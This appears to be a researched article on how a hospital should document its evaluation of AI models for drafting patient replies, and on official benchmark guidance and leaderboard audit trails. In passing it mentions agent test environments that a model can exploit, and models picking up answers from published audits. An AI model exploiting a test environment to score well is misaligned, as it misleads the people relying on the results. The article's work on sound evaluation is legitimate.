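The hospital should record its decision, because the people who ran the checks may have left by the time someone asks why it chose this model. The record should start with the claim, including the hospital's limit of three extra corrections per hundred drafts. The hospital should write that limit down before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to pick one that favours the model it already likes. NAAIMES considers it best practice to agree the objectives and approach before collecting data.

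The record also needs to identify the exact version of MedQA by giving the number of options per question, the file's hash and a list of any questions the doctors removed. For each model, it should give the version, provider, date and settings. The model's name isn't enough because, according to NAAIMES, the same model can have materially different abilities when served by different providers. NAAIMES also recommends keeping every input and output, recording the version of the testing code, and labelling which runs were trials and which was final.

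Next comes the evidence for each check, with the unknowns and whether anyone has looked into them.

The record should name the people who did each check and state their interests. A manager who has negotiated a discount with one supplier may look less hard for faults in its model, and the answers about training data come from companies that want the contract. The evidence still has value, but later readers need to know about these interests to allow for them.

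Finally, the hospital should list the events that would reopen the decision.

| Event | What to do again |
|---|---|
| A supplier releases a new model, or changes the old one under the same name | The questions about training data, the MedQA run and the comparison of drafts |
| A new version of MedQA appears | A comparison with the stored file, then a run of every model on the same version |
| Someone reports that a model trained on the test questions | The contamination checks for that model and for others that may share its training data |
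| Every new candidate clears 70% easily | The decision to run MedQA at all, since it no longer affects the choice |
| The hospital starts sending some drafts without a clinician's review | Everything, beginning with a new claim |

The fourth event is a mild form of saturation. A minimum score stays meaningful no matter how many models pass it, but checking it stops being worth the effort.

### What official guidance asks for

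NIST released its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. As of early December, NIST's list of updates didn't include a final version. The draft has nine voluntary practices in three groups, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff, including those at organisations that deploy AI. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective.

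According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST's draft asks evaluators to state what they want to measure and how they will use the result, and then to document what each benchmark measures and whether it measures the target directly or only as a proxy. MedQA would be a proxy. Smith also reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks most suitable for structured tasks with stable, verifiable answers, and less suitable where judgement is subjective or people take part. Drafting replies for clinicians to edit is clearly one of the less suitable tasks.

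NIST asks evaluators to report a measure of uncertainty and to make claims no broader than the benchmark supports. They should also share the details of the test and consider releasing results for each item. Under these practices, the hospital could report that a model got 93% of American practice questions right, but not that the model is safe for its patients. NIST has observed elsewhere that claims about what AI systems can do often don't match what the benchmark measured.

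The NAAIMES document, published on 23 July, is the first best-practice guidance from a network of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union (announced in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). It builds on the NIST draft. Evaluators should record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is conceptually related to it, or predicts an outcome they care about. If it is only conceptually related, they should justify the relationship with evidence from actual uses and expert knowledge. They should also read test items where possible and check that the difficulty suits the models.

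NAAIMES warns that automatic scoring can push evaluators towards whatever is easy to mark by machine, which fairly describes how a hospital ends up considering a multiple-choice exam. It suggests that automated tests can work well for screening, alongside periodic human review. But it does not cover how to interpret results, so the hospital could follow every recommendation and still not know what to do with the scores.

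In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, Princeton researchers also want evaluators to report how bad a system's worst failures are. They note that an agent with 90% accuracy might be good enough if a person checks its work, but inadequate if nobody does. This supports deciding again whether to use the benchmark if clinicians' review ends.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights organisation, and 17 other groups submitted the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which draws on NFHA's own test of whether language models steer home buyers by race. NFHA found that the most consequential choices came at the start, when evaluators decide what to measure. Staff who checked the raw data by hand also caught invented content and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. NFHA wants stricter standards for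 high-stakes uses such as healthcare, separate results for legally protected groups, and advice on what to do when a system proves unfit for its purpose.

Separate results are a good idea for the hospital, but they require a lot of data. If 90 of its 900 messages come from patients with a particular disability, and 4% of a model's drafts need corrections, only about four drafts in that group would need them. The hospital would have to collect more messages from these patients or accept that it could detect only a large difference.

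The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) objects that the draft doesn't say how often to repeat an evaluation or what should trigger a new one. The group also wants reports that make sense to people without technical training, such as insurers. Similarly, a hospital board is more likely to understand "three more drafts in every hundred need a safety correction" than a confidence interval around an exam score.

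NIST has since published two drafts that may suit the hospital better. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the first, AI 200-2 from August, which sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives instead of using the same test for everyone. NIST opened the second for comment in November with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" is short for super intelligence). Uplift is the difference an AI system makes to how well people can do a task, compared with their usual methods. To measure it, the hospital would compare clinicians who edit AI-written drafts with clinicians who write their own replies, which none of its checks has done.

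### Audit trails for leaderboards

The hospital's record helps others only if the hospital publishes it. Ganhotra proposes a similar record for every public ranking, with the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would show how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests enforce, what the makers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would include a second score for that part.

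He would apply the rule to companies' private benchmarks as well. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal programming test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but did not disclose what the test contained or who had checked it. He also complains that OpenAI's audits of the two SWE-bench versions did not include a verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate the scores using only the sound tasks.

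Benchmarks outside programming need this too. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, reports that audits often find flaws in widely used tests of AI agents, including incomplete scoring and environments that a model can exploit.

The obvious objection to these checks is the time they take, but many users can share one audit of a public benchmark. If two doctors spend three minutes each on 100 MedQA questions, the check takes ten hours, plus time to settle disagreements. Programming tasks take much longer, and OpenAI's engineers made 1,430 judgements on SWE-Bench Pro (five on each of 286 tasks). If fifty hospitals each checked MedQA, they would spend at least 500 hours in total to learn roughly what they could all learn from one good audit. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for open-source tests, because builders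 who start from existing tools can spend their effort on expertise and validation.

Publishing an audit can also expose the test. Explaining that a task has an unstated requirement for a function called `get_annotation` gives the answer to any model later trained on that explanation. An audit trail could avoid most of this by listing only each task's number and type of fault. For MedQA the risk hardly matters, because its questions and answers have been public for years. An independent auditor of a private test could publish only the totals. NIST's programme for testing models on hidden data may eventually help, but its first phase accepts only a few outside models and tasks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into early results.

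The burden on small teams is a more serious problem. If leaderboards refused every benchmark without a full audit, a university group with a good test and no budget would drop out, while large companies could pay for the audit. NAAIMES leaves open which checks an evaluator with few resources should do first. A sensible start would be quick checks that could rule the benchmark out, such as reading ten items and testing the scorer on answers with known marks. Leaderboards could also accept a short record that states what nobody has checked. This would be more informative than the empty phrases people write when a form requires an answer, which the NeurIPS metadata rule may also encourage.

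Even a thorough audit trail would give a buyer only part of the information they need. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director would learn from the audit trail that some of the tasks were broken or leaked. But even if every task were sound, the director would still have to try the model on some of the company's own bug reports to find out whether it could sort them.
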